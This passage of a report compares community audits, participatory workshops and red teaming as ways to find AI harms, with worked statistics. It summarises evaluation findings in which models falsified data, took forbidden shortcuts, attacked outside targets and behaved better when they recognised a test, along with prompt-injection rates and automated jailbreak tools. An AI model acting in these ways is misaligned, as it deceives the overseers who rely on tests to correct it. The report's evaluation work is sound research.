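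OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, contains a better comparison. It reports how often attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads would succeed at least once in 15 tries. The estimates are 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures allow 15 tries, so the lower one favours Astra. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Sol's 27.0 per cent would correspond to about 2 per cent for a single try. Comparing that figure with Astra's 8.5 per cent for 15 tries would make the older model look safer.

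The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of attacks that programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do worse. To partly check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half of the attacks from a program it had not used in training. That is a sensible precaution, but a fairer comparison of old and new models would also include attacks designed against the new one.

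Some requests in published tests are harmless to answer. One of the 160 requests put to Llama 2 was for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that clearly broke no rule. A model that gives useful answers to such requests gets a worse safety score.

### How far judges agree

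A red team's success rate also depends on who decides what counts as a success. In Kim, Tanase and Mallon's study of chatbots and disability, two labellers gave the same verdict on 73 per cent of the answers, but most of those were answers they both considered harmless. Of the 210 answers that at least one labeller called harmful, both called only 67 harmful. That is 32 per cent agreement, by the measure used for the two teams at the start of this section.

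Some of the 73 per cent agreement would have happened by chance. On average, a labeller called about 26 per cent of the answers harmful, and two people who each picked that share at random would agree on about 61 per cent of the answers. Corrected for this, the labellers' agreement was roughly 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Participants' backgrounds also affect which harms they flag. In both the *STAR* study and the disability study, people flagged harms to their own group more readily than outsiders did, although the disability study had only one outsider.

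Who sits on a panel can change its result, even if every member would give the same verdicts again. Suppose claimants would call 30 in 100 of the housing chatbot's replies humiliating, and housing officers would call 10 humiliating. A panel with equal numbers of each would report an average of 20, and a panel of four claimants and one officer would report 26. Readers could see why the figures differ if each panel published the claimants' and officers' verdicts separately. Members' backgrounds should matter less when they judge whether the chatbot stated the income limit correctly, because they can look up the answer.

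Many testers now avoid disagreement by using a single AI model as the judge, as Feffer and colleagues did. That makes verdicts easier to repeat, but it doesn't make them right. If *c* is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, *f* is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, and the model's true failure rate is *r*, the judge will on average report a rate of

*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*).

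*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two models that both give harmful answers half the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each. The judge nevertheless reports a failure rate of 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. This happens if it catches 76 per cent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent for the second. In practice, researchers testing several models found that their AI judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but seldom made that mistake with other models.

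Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model. The estimated true rate is (reported rate − *f*)/(*c* − *f*). In the example, (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and the second model's figures give the same result. The correction is only as reliable as the checkers' agreement on what is harmful.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use if it can tell them apart. Several red teams could then agree that it is safe and all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 4 per cent of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of its tests, a red team will measure 2 per cent. If its successor recognises nine in ten but is otherwise identical, the team will measure 0.4 per cent, and the successor will look five times safer even though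 it behaves the same in ordinary use.

Late-2026 models recognise tests often enough to affect what a group can conclude from the results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine Astra before its release. According to the system card, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the first setting. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given the recognition rates and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

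Test recognition in half the runs could not by itself explain the gap between 36 and 0.17 per cent. If it had hidden all the misbehaviour in half of Astra's runs, the rate in the other half would still be only about 0.34 per cent. However, Apollo could count recognition only when the model wrote it down. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so. The recognition rates for Astra may be too low for the same reason.

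OpenAI tried to check how much the models' recognition of a test affected its own results. It took 54,218 past coding tasks by its staff and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next step in a simulation. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had done so, the fall was about 57 per cent, so voiced suspicion does not account for the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still might. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less dependable guide.

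A more direct approach is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57 per cent of runs without the sentence and 53 per cent with it. Only the sentence differed, so the finding is causal, at least for that task. However, peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and chose the sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The 34 per cent may also underestimate how often the model would ordinarily take the shortcut, since it could have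 suspected a test without the extra sentence.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which it seemed to have internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case, and notes that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

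A transcript of a failure keeps most of its value even if the model recognised that it was being tested, because the model did produce the behaviour in that setting. A test that finds no failures loses more of its value if the model recognised it. Community data audits largely avoid this problem when they draw on records of ordinary use, since claimants asking the housing chatbot about their rent were not testing it.

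### What a second group can repeat

A second group can repeat a calculation or an attack to check whether the first group reported it correctly. Only a new investigation, done from the start, shows whether another group would have found the same problems.

| Method | What a second group can usually repeat | What it would have to do afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Community data audit | The analysis, using the same records | Collect records from other people |
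| Red teaming | A saved attack on the same version of the system | Search for attacks |
| Participatory design session | The sorting of notes into themes | Hold the session with other people |

Data audits are the easiest to check. Anyone with the Uber drivers' files could recalculate their pay. A team that left out waiting time would get a much higher figure, but a reader could see why. The two RisCanvi audits' disagreement about randomness can also be traced to their data, since Eticas used substitute data and Dribia had access to the justice department's records. But the Uber drivers chose to supply their files, and analysing the same files again would not remove that self-selection. That would take new drivers, preferably chosen at random.

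Public training data allow a stronger check, because a second speaker of a language can draw a new random sample. If half the lines in a corpus are unusable, the unusable share can easily differ by chance by up to 14 percentage points between two samples of 100 lines. A larger gap would suggest that the speakers applied the labels differently or that the corpus changed.

Red-teamers can replay a successful attack if they have saved the prompts, the settings and the exact version of the model. OpenAI routinely runs attacks from earlier rounds on new models to check that old faults have not returned. A failed replay is harder to interpret. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time will fail 20 times in a row in about two cases out of three, so 20 failures do not show that the first team made a mistake. The company may also have repaired the fault or withdrawn that version of the model. For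 these reasons, a report that an attack worked in 7 of 50 tries is more useful than a single striking transcript.

Replaying an attack is also much easier than finding it, so two teams might each reproduce every item on the other's list even if the agreement between their lists was only 21 per cent.

Workshops are the hardest to repeat. The same participants cannot hold the same session twice, because by the second time they have heard one another's ideas, and different participants bring different experience. A second team of researchers can sort the original notes into themes, much as the usability evaluators watched the same recordings, but this tests only the interpretation. The four Hawai'i workshops differed over both the pineapple puzzle and government oversight of the tool, which gives some idea of how much groups vary. When groups agree, the organisers have to rule out that they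 did so because they used the same worksheet.

Two workshops may list different harms and both be right, for example if one is held with Polish-speaking claimants and the other with home carers. Sauro makes the same point about usability testing, where several evaluators with different perspectives will find more problems than several who think alike. Low agreement is more worrying when the groups are similar, or when the organisers present one session's ranking of harms as the community's.

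Replications are rarest where the evidence depends most on people. Feffer and colleagues could vary the instructions 45 ways because programs did the red teaming, and they hope to prompt similar studies with human red-teamers. No published exercise appears to have given two separate human teams the same model, instructions and time, and then reported how much their findings overlapped. The *Queering the Audits* session has been held only once, and its four groups each worked on a different scenario, so no two groups produced lists for the same system.

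Testing whether another group would reach the same findings would not be especially expensive. An organiser with 40 red-teamers could randomly split them into two teams of 20, keep the teams apart, and decide in advance what counts as a match between two findings. Someone who did not know which team had written which entry would then match the findings. The overlap would show how much the findings depended on who took part, and could also help estimate how many problems both teams had missed.

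## What each method finds and what it misses

Kennedy and colleagues describe the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", but no one has a complete list of a system's harms to compare the results with. A team can count the problems it has found, but to work out its coverage it has to estimate how many remain unfound, and every such estimate relies on assumptions about how people search.

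### Estimating the problems that nobody found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about 30% of the population. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many faults their inspectors have missed.

It also works for the two teams that found 40 and 30 problems in the housing chatbot, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the problems, its own list of 30 implies a total of

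40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 58 distinct problems out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 have not been found. Because the overlap is small, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from roughly 65 to 130. With the more lenient matching, which gave 18 shared problems, the estimated total falls to 67 and the number not yet found falls to 15.

The formula assumes that the second team was equally likely to find a problem whether or not the first team had found it. That is rarely true, because some problems are easy for any team to find and others are hard. Suppose the chatbot has another 60 problems like the carer's refusal, which neither team could find because no single answer is wrong. The two lists would be the same, and the formula would still give a total of 100 instead of 160. The formula will therefore tend to underestimate what two similar teams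 have missed, especially if they had the same instructions.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested capture-recapture estimates on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) shows how often different reviewers can miss the same problems. Eight AI agents searched computer code for known flaws, so the researchers could count every miss. The best agents each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If the top three had missed flaws independently of one another, about one flaw in 64 would have escaped all three, but about one in ten did. All eight agents together found only one more flaw than the best four, and they missed 23. The study tested for faults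 in ordinary software rather than harms from AI, but there are hardly any complete lists of AI harms to test against.

The formula instead overestimates the total when two groups look in different places. If a workshop finds 25 problems, a red team finds 40 and only two appear on both lists, the formula gives a total of 500. That is probably far too high, since the small overlap mostly reflects the difference between the methods. The formula is best used with similar teams, and its result is best treated as a rough minimum.

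*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a different statistical tool, Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen. The basic version divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If the tenants' association sorts 400 complaints and finds 20 kinds of problem that each appear once, about 5 per cent of further complaints should be of a new kind. This assumes that later complaints come from the same mix of people. If the form is only in English, the 5 per cent does not cover the problems of claimants who can't fill it in.

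### How many people and how many tries

The organisers of a participatory design session can decide how many participants they need by using the formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's chance of noticing a particular harm and *n* is the number of participants. If each person has a 5 per cent chance, at least one person in a group of 16 will notice the harm 56 per cent of the time, and at least one in a group of 60 will notice it 95 per cent of the time. Sixteen people took part in the *Queering the Audits* workshop, but the organisers split them between four scenarios. Four people examining one scenario would notice such a harm only 19 per cent of the time.

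The formula treats participants as interchangeable and independent. In a real discussion, one claimant's story may remind others of their own, or a confident speaker may put them off telling it. Recruitment also matters. Suppose that one claimant in ten is a home carer with irregular hours, that each carer has an even chance of raising the income problem, and that nobody else would think of it. A claimant chosen at random has a 5 per cent chance of raising it, as before, but a group of five carers has a 97 per cent chance and a group of 60 office workers on fixed salaries has none. Five well-chosen people can therefore do better than sixty, but organisers often hold the session because they don't yet know whose experience matters.

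Testers who see no failures in *n* independent tries can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The arithmetic is the same as for rare lines in training data. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean conversations, the chatbot could still be wrong up to 1 per cent of the time, or up to 200 times a month if it handles 20,000 conversations a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tries.

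The rule applies only to the kind of use that the tries represent, and only if the judge would recognise a failure. Three hundred questions that a tester made up in English are weak evidence of how a system handles questions in Polish. Even a random sample is a poor way to look for rare, serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI in medical consultations, points out that reviewing a sample of cases can establish whether those cases involved harm, but can't systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most or show which types of case are most prone to error.

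### People and programs on fixed tests

Programs can make thousands of attempts with little effort, and several studies from 2025 suggest that they are better than people at red teaming. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. The site's 30 language-model challenges included getting a chatbot to reveal hidden text. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand.

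These figures compare people who used scripts with people who did not. Of the 347 cases in the automated group, 187 combined scripts with work by hand. Users also chose their own method, and those able to write a script were probably more skilled already. They made far more attempts too, averaging 472.5 per automated session against 8 per manual one, which matters because only about 2 per cent of single attempts succeed. The researchers' sorting rules initially labelled any session of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so the manual group includes many people who sent a few messages and left. People who succeeded by hand were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for those who used scripts. Mulla and colleagues think this is partly because people don't write scripts for easy challenges.

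*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons why it is difficult to compare human attackers with automated ones. Open competitions attract many inexperienced people, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a skilled one can do. Each attempt also takes far more effort for a person than for a program, so measuring success per attempt can make an efficient program look weak.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI models working alone on 70 challenges from the same website, usually ten times each. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 at least once and succeeded in 46.9 per cent of all its runs. Models typically needed minutes, while people averaged hours or days. But the human times probably include breaks, since people averaged 41.6 hours on one challenge that 82 per cent of them solved. Mulla and colleagues, who used data from the same website, counted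 all the time from a person's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks.

People also solved challenges that no model solved. On one of these, 99 of the 444 people who tried succeeded. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current models would very probably solve more.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads research papers about attacks, turns them into working methods and learns which combinations succeed. The program made the model Llama 3.1 70B comply with 82 per cent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, compared with 67 per cent for the next-best method. The other methods were programs and fixed templates, not teams of people, and one of them did better than AutoRedTeamer against GPT-4o (76 per cent to 69). AutoRedTeamer also produced test cases as varied as those in a human-curated benchmark, across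 314 categories of risk that the researchers took from an existing list.

These results are good evidence that programs search a fixed set of harms faster and more cheaply than people do. They don't show that the program with the most successes searches most widely. In Erdem's study of AI attackers, the most reliable model never tried a stolen password on another service, so it could miss weaknesses that depend on password reuse. A model that changed its strategy in almost every run succeeded less often but explored more of the target.

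### Harms that are not on the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that programs beat human red-teamers on fixed benchmarks but rejects the conclusion that the humans are becoming unnecessary. A benchmark's designers fix its threat model in advance, and a program can search the harms they listed ever more thoroughly without discovering one they left out. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the mismatch between the people a test is written for and the people who use the system.

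The argument draws on two older fields. For about twenty years, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation or from criminals exploiting human procedures. Researchers later recovered secret keys by measuring how long a device took to compute or how much current it drew.

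US regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen level in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen levels that the device showed as normal.

These cases make it plausible that a careful test can miss a whole class of failures. They are weaker evidence for Gaikwad's further claim that the remedy has to come from outside the original community. The papers that introduced timing attacks and attacks based on hardware errors appeared at leading cryptography conferences, so they did not come from very far outside the field.

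One tester told Ren and colleagues that experts must supply the first examples and principles when an automated tool enters a field where it has no data.

But software can find harms that nobody has listed if it reads what users write. The study of Reddit's ChatGPT forum identified topics without a preset list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to build a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts, but notes that the taxonomy probably under-represents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. Gaikwad's argument is therefore strong for programs that attack from a fixed list but weaker for programs that learn from people's accounts, although the latter miss harms that people don't post about.

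Gaikwad considers the objection that developers can fix what they missed as reports come in after release. This helps, but databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so developers may never learn of harms that such news doesn't cover.

According to the paper, evidence against its thesis would include an automated attacker that used an English-centred list of harms and still found local harms elsewhere as often as evaluators from those places did. Gaikwad's experiment did not test this.

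### Seventy-five requests in six languages

Gaikwad machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each request in English and the five other languages, and another model labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped 25 requests about copyright because they measured the model's ability, since it could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

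For the other 75 requests, the judge found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3 per cent). There were five in Tagalog, seven each in Hindi and Yoruba, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. With no unsafe answers in 75 tries, the true rate in English could still be as high as about 4 per cent by the 3/*n* rule.

The 375 answers came from the same 75 requests in five languages, so they are not 375 separate pieces of evidence. A request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too. Gaikwad's statistical test does not account for this, so its result (*p* = 0.0013) looks too certain. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids the problem. Five requests got an unsafe answer in Tagalog but not in English, and none got one in English but not in Tagalog. If language made no difference, all five would go that way only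 one time in 32. For Swahili, where all eight went that way, the chance is one in 256. Reusing the requests therefore weakens the evidence that language matters, but it does not account for these differences.

The judge's labels are a bigger worry, because no speaker of the five languages checked them. If the judge wrongly flagged 9 per cent of harmless answers in those languages and none in English, those errors would account for the whole difference. A bad translation could also change a request's meaning. Gaikwad treats the results as a lower bound because machine translation loses local meaning, but false flags would push the figures up. A Swahili speaker could read the eight flagged Swahili answers in minutes, and one confirmed case would be enough to show that the model can give harmful answers in Swahili. The tested model dates from 2024 and is much smaller than today's leading models,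 so its failure rates are weak evidence of theirs.

The experiment's requests came from an existing list, so any failures were known harms in new languages. Once a person had decided which languages to add, software found the failures without a native speaker's help. The results suggest that developers who test only in English miss failures, but they don't show that local evaluators find kinds of harm that programs cannot.

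### What 155 African experts contributed

Gaikwad also cites *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a test that starts from local knowledge. For an earlier Google project, 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written 8,091 questions. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the dangers. *UbuntuGuard* started from some of the English questions, and machines did most of the remaining work. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should handle each question. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate put everything into African languages.

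Four volunteers each checked 20 of the translations in their own language. For the other languages, the researchers relied on an automatic quality score. They excluded Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because its translations scored close to zero, which left ten African languages.

Abdullahi and colleagues used the conversations to test 15 models as monitors that detect whether a chatbot has broken its rules. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and both missed violations and false alarms lower them.

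| Monitor | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

All 15 models except PolyGuard did worse when everything was in an African language than when it was in English. A developer who tested these monitors only in English would usually overestimate how well they protected people who speak Hausa or Zulu. Translation errors may explain some of the drop. The results also add to the doubts about Gaikwad's judge, which was a smaller version of Llama Guard 3.

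*UbuntuGuard* compares languages but doesn't compare experts with automated attackers, so it can't show how many of the experts' concerns those attackers would have missed. It also started from English questions and used machine translation, which may have removed some of the slang and mixed language that make local knowledge useful.

In *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote country-specific scenarios and requests for ten African languages, and three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. Reviewers then checked and corrected the machine translations. This makes the labels more trustworthy than *UbuntuGuard*'s, but people checking a model's scenarios can reject an unrealistic one more easily than they can notice what the model left out. Two specialists in AI ethics and governance in Africa helped with the list of harms, which should have reduced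 that problem.

Specialised safety monitors again did worse than general-purpose models. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their replies in Wolof were inadequate. A careless judge would count such a reply as a refusal and rate the model safe, even though a later version with better Wolof could help with the same request.

### No study compares all three methods

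No published study appears to have run a community data audit, a participatory design session and a red-team exercise on the same system and compared what they found. The *Queering the Audits* workshop, for example, had no other audit alongside it. The work on RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, is a partial exception because it used both interviews and statistics. Neither method could have supplied the other's findings, since the interviews showed how little prisoners knew about the tool and official records showed its error rates.

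*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) comes closest to comparing lay, expert and automated findings. Large language models, students and experts rated the harmfulness of smaller models' output. The large models agreed with one another but not with either group of people. This is a reason not to treat agreement among AI judges as proof that they are right, although newer models may do better. The people and programs were given outputs to judge, so the study does not show which harms they would find by themselves.

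A proper comparison would apply each method to the same system with similar resources, then combine the harms they found into one list. If the list had 60 harms and the participatory design sessions had found 24 of them, their coverage would be at most 40 per cent, because all three methods could have missed some harms.

### What each method tends to catch

The table generalises from individual cases such as the Uber audit and the Hawai'i workshops, since nobody has measured these tendencies directly.

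| Harm | Community data audit | Participatory design session | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow economic harm | Catches it if records cover months or years | Can suggest a cause, but not the size of the loss | Usually misses it, because no single output is wrong |
| Cultural misrepresentation | Catches it if people who know the culture inspect the data | Often catches it and can explain why it matters | Catches it if testers know the culture and have instructions to look |
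| Exclusion | Misses people who left no records | Catches it if excluded people attend | Can find barriers in the interface, but not who gave up |
| Misuse | Finds it only after it has left a trace | Can identify likely abusers and targets | Often catches it, especially when success is easy to define |
| Rare severe failures | Misses most of them unless the records are very large | Catches those that somebody has met or can foresee | Can trigger some on purpose, but cannot say how often they happen |
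| Harm to people who never use the system | Catches it if auditors identify these people and can get records about them | Catches it if they attend | Mostly misses it, apart from outputs about them |

Red teams are better placed to find rare failures because they can create unusual circumstances instead of waiting for them. Suppose the housing chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a claimant mentions both an eviction notice and a violent partner, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 400 conversations has about a 4 per cent chance of including a case. A tester can try the combination in a minute, but only if someone thinks of it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to look for AI failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations.

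Harm to people who never use a system can be even harder to find by testing the system. A red team can find that the chatbot reveals the address of a tenant who has never used it, because the address appears in an answer. But if the housing office closes its telephone line after launching the chatbot, people without internet access have nobody to ask, and a red team can't find that harm because the chatbot produces no output for them. Majumdar and colleagues criticise red teaming for concentrating on models and neglecting the larger systems around them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that red teaming can also miss harms that arise only when many people use a system.

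An audit of the chatbot's logs would also miss people who have stopped claiming rent support since the telephone line closed. To find them, the tenants' association would need a list of everyone entitled to the support, so it could check who no longer claims it. A workshop might reveal the problem sooner, but not if the association advertised the workshop only on its website.

A group can fill some of each method's gaps by using the three in sequence. Once a carer in a workshop has explained why she guesses her income, testers can add the problem to their threat model and run the chatbot through hundreds of irregular work patterns to see which answers trigger it. The association can look for the same problem in a random sample of past claims to estimate how many people it affected. To learn about claimants who appear in none of the three, the association would have to interview a random sample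 from the list of people entitled to support.

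## What developers, regulators and courts do with the findings

Even if the tenants' association can show that the housing chatbot turns away carers who have to guess their monthly income, it can't change the chatbot or repay anyone's losses itself. It has to persuade the supplier, a regulator or a court to act, and each needs different evidence.

### What each audience needs

A developer needs a failure that its engineers can reproduce, because otherwise they can't find the cause or check that a repair has worked. OpenAI (2026) set a threshold for this in March, when it began paying outsiders for reports of safety problems that don't count as security flaws. If a report concerns planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent, the attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time. The announcement gives no minimum number of tries. A reporter whose attack works in 10 of 20 tries nominally meets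 the threshold, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. Fifteen successes in 20 tries would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above half.

The threshold saves engineers' time, but it doesn't measure how dangerous an attack is. An attack that works one time in ten would fall below it, even though an attacker could repeat the attempt. OpenAI also excludes prompts that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. The carer's problem is perfectly reproducible, but an engineer who reran the conversation would see the software working correctly. The association would therefore have to send her explanation with the transcript. Practitioners who read WeAudit's reports valued that kind of explanation most.

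A regulator needs a pattern and a legal duty that the pattern breaches, so what an outside group should measure depends on the duty. In a case Xiao and colleagues describe, Spain's data protection authority fined Plastic Forte for using face recognition without proper consent. Because the violation concerned consent, a careful count of misread faces would have added little to the case.

A court needs a claimant who has lost something, evidence that the system caused the loss, and admissible records. The Polish-speaking tenant would need her saved conversation, proof of its date, and some evidence that she would have received the money if the chatbot had answered correctly. In a British civil case, she would have to show that this was more likely than not. She would not need to know how many other people the chatbot had misled, though that number could help show that the office should have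 noticed the problem. A red-teamer who posed as a tenant has lost nothing and can only support somebody else's claim.

| Method | Developer | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community data audit | Shows how widespread a fault is, but not always what to repair | Often the best match, if the pattern breaches a duty already in force | Can supply dated records, but each claimant still has to prove a loss |
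| Participatory design session | Explains what to change, but may leave nothing to rerun | Suggests what to investigate | Can bring claimants and witnesses forward |
| Red teaming | The best match, if the testers saved the prompts and the version | Shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does | Shows that the claimant's account is possible |

### What gets lost on the way to the engineers

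Somebody usually has to turn what participants say into something a technical team can use. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who do this for machine-learning projects, whom they call "participation brokers". The brokers worked for universities, companies, campaign groups or a government, on projects in the United States, Europe, Africa, South Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

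Much of the context disappears when participants' knowledge becomes data. Brokers generally chose the categories before participants labelled anything, and participants grew frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to the format a model required. One broker said it was difficult to get people to express their needs "correctly". An engineer could reduce the carer's story to the label "wrong income entered", which would be accurate but would attribute the mistake to her and leave out the question that caused it.

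Brokers also found it harder to involve people affected by a system than people who used it. One who worked on a medical tool said the field was "nowhere near" having patients help develop algorithms. In a survey of practitioners, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32 per cent said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved any of them.

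Participants may also lose the chance to reject a system. Several brokers showed people a working model at the start because few could picture what machine learning might do for them. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that starting with a model can rule out the option of not using one. In some projects, however, local experts tested the finished model and decided whether it was good enough to use, which gave them more power than most workshops offer.

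Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration, so ordinary projects probably lose more. But the researchers heard only from the brokers, and participants might have named other losses or minded some of these less.

### Glasgow's tool for auditors without AI expertise

A team led by the University of Glasgow is trying to let affected people set the criteria for auditing AI systems. The university's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages. The person or organisation starting the audit describes the AI system in plain language, then invites its users and the people its decisions affect to take part. The participants identify possible benefits and harms, choose ways to measure them, and each give the system a pass or a fail on their own criteria. Whoever started the audit then collects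 the results and decides what to do about them.

Measurement is the hardest part for participants, as the 2025 study of SPARRA, the Scottish hospital-admissions tool, also found. The team held workshops where 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents examined SPARRA and a prototype that analyses children's speech to assess their bonds with their carers. Participants felt daunted by having to measure impacts but welcomed step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the impacts they named are missing from current harm taxonomies.

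The participants also found pass or fail too restrictive and wanted a third option for unclear cases, which the tool's February release did not offer. Even with a third option, nine fails from twelve claimants would not mean that the housing chatbot harms three-quarters of all claimants. If the housing office had started the audit, it could file the result and change nothing. The tenants' association could start an audit instead, but it would need to learn enough about the chatbot to describe it accurately. The project runs until March 2028, so the tool may change considerably.

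### The plan for coordinated flaw reporting

A red-teamer who finds a reproducible failure may not know where to report it, and an attack that works on one company's model often works on others. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI had nothing like the established procedures for reporting weaknesses in ordinary software. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised a fuller plan by 34 researchers in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The researchers proposed a standard report, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, bounties for more than security flaws, and a centre that would pass each report to every company concerned.

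The standard report now exists as a working form called FLARE-AI. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms recorded only the model's name.

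FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the third is yes, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter has to complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report that other organisations' computers can read.

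Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the form on 1 July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Specialists shaped it, so it is also unclear how well it would work for a carer with a complaint about rent support.

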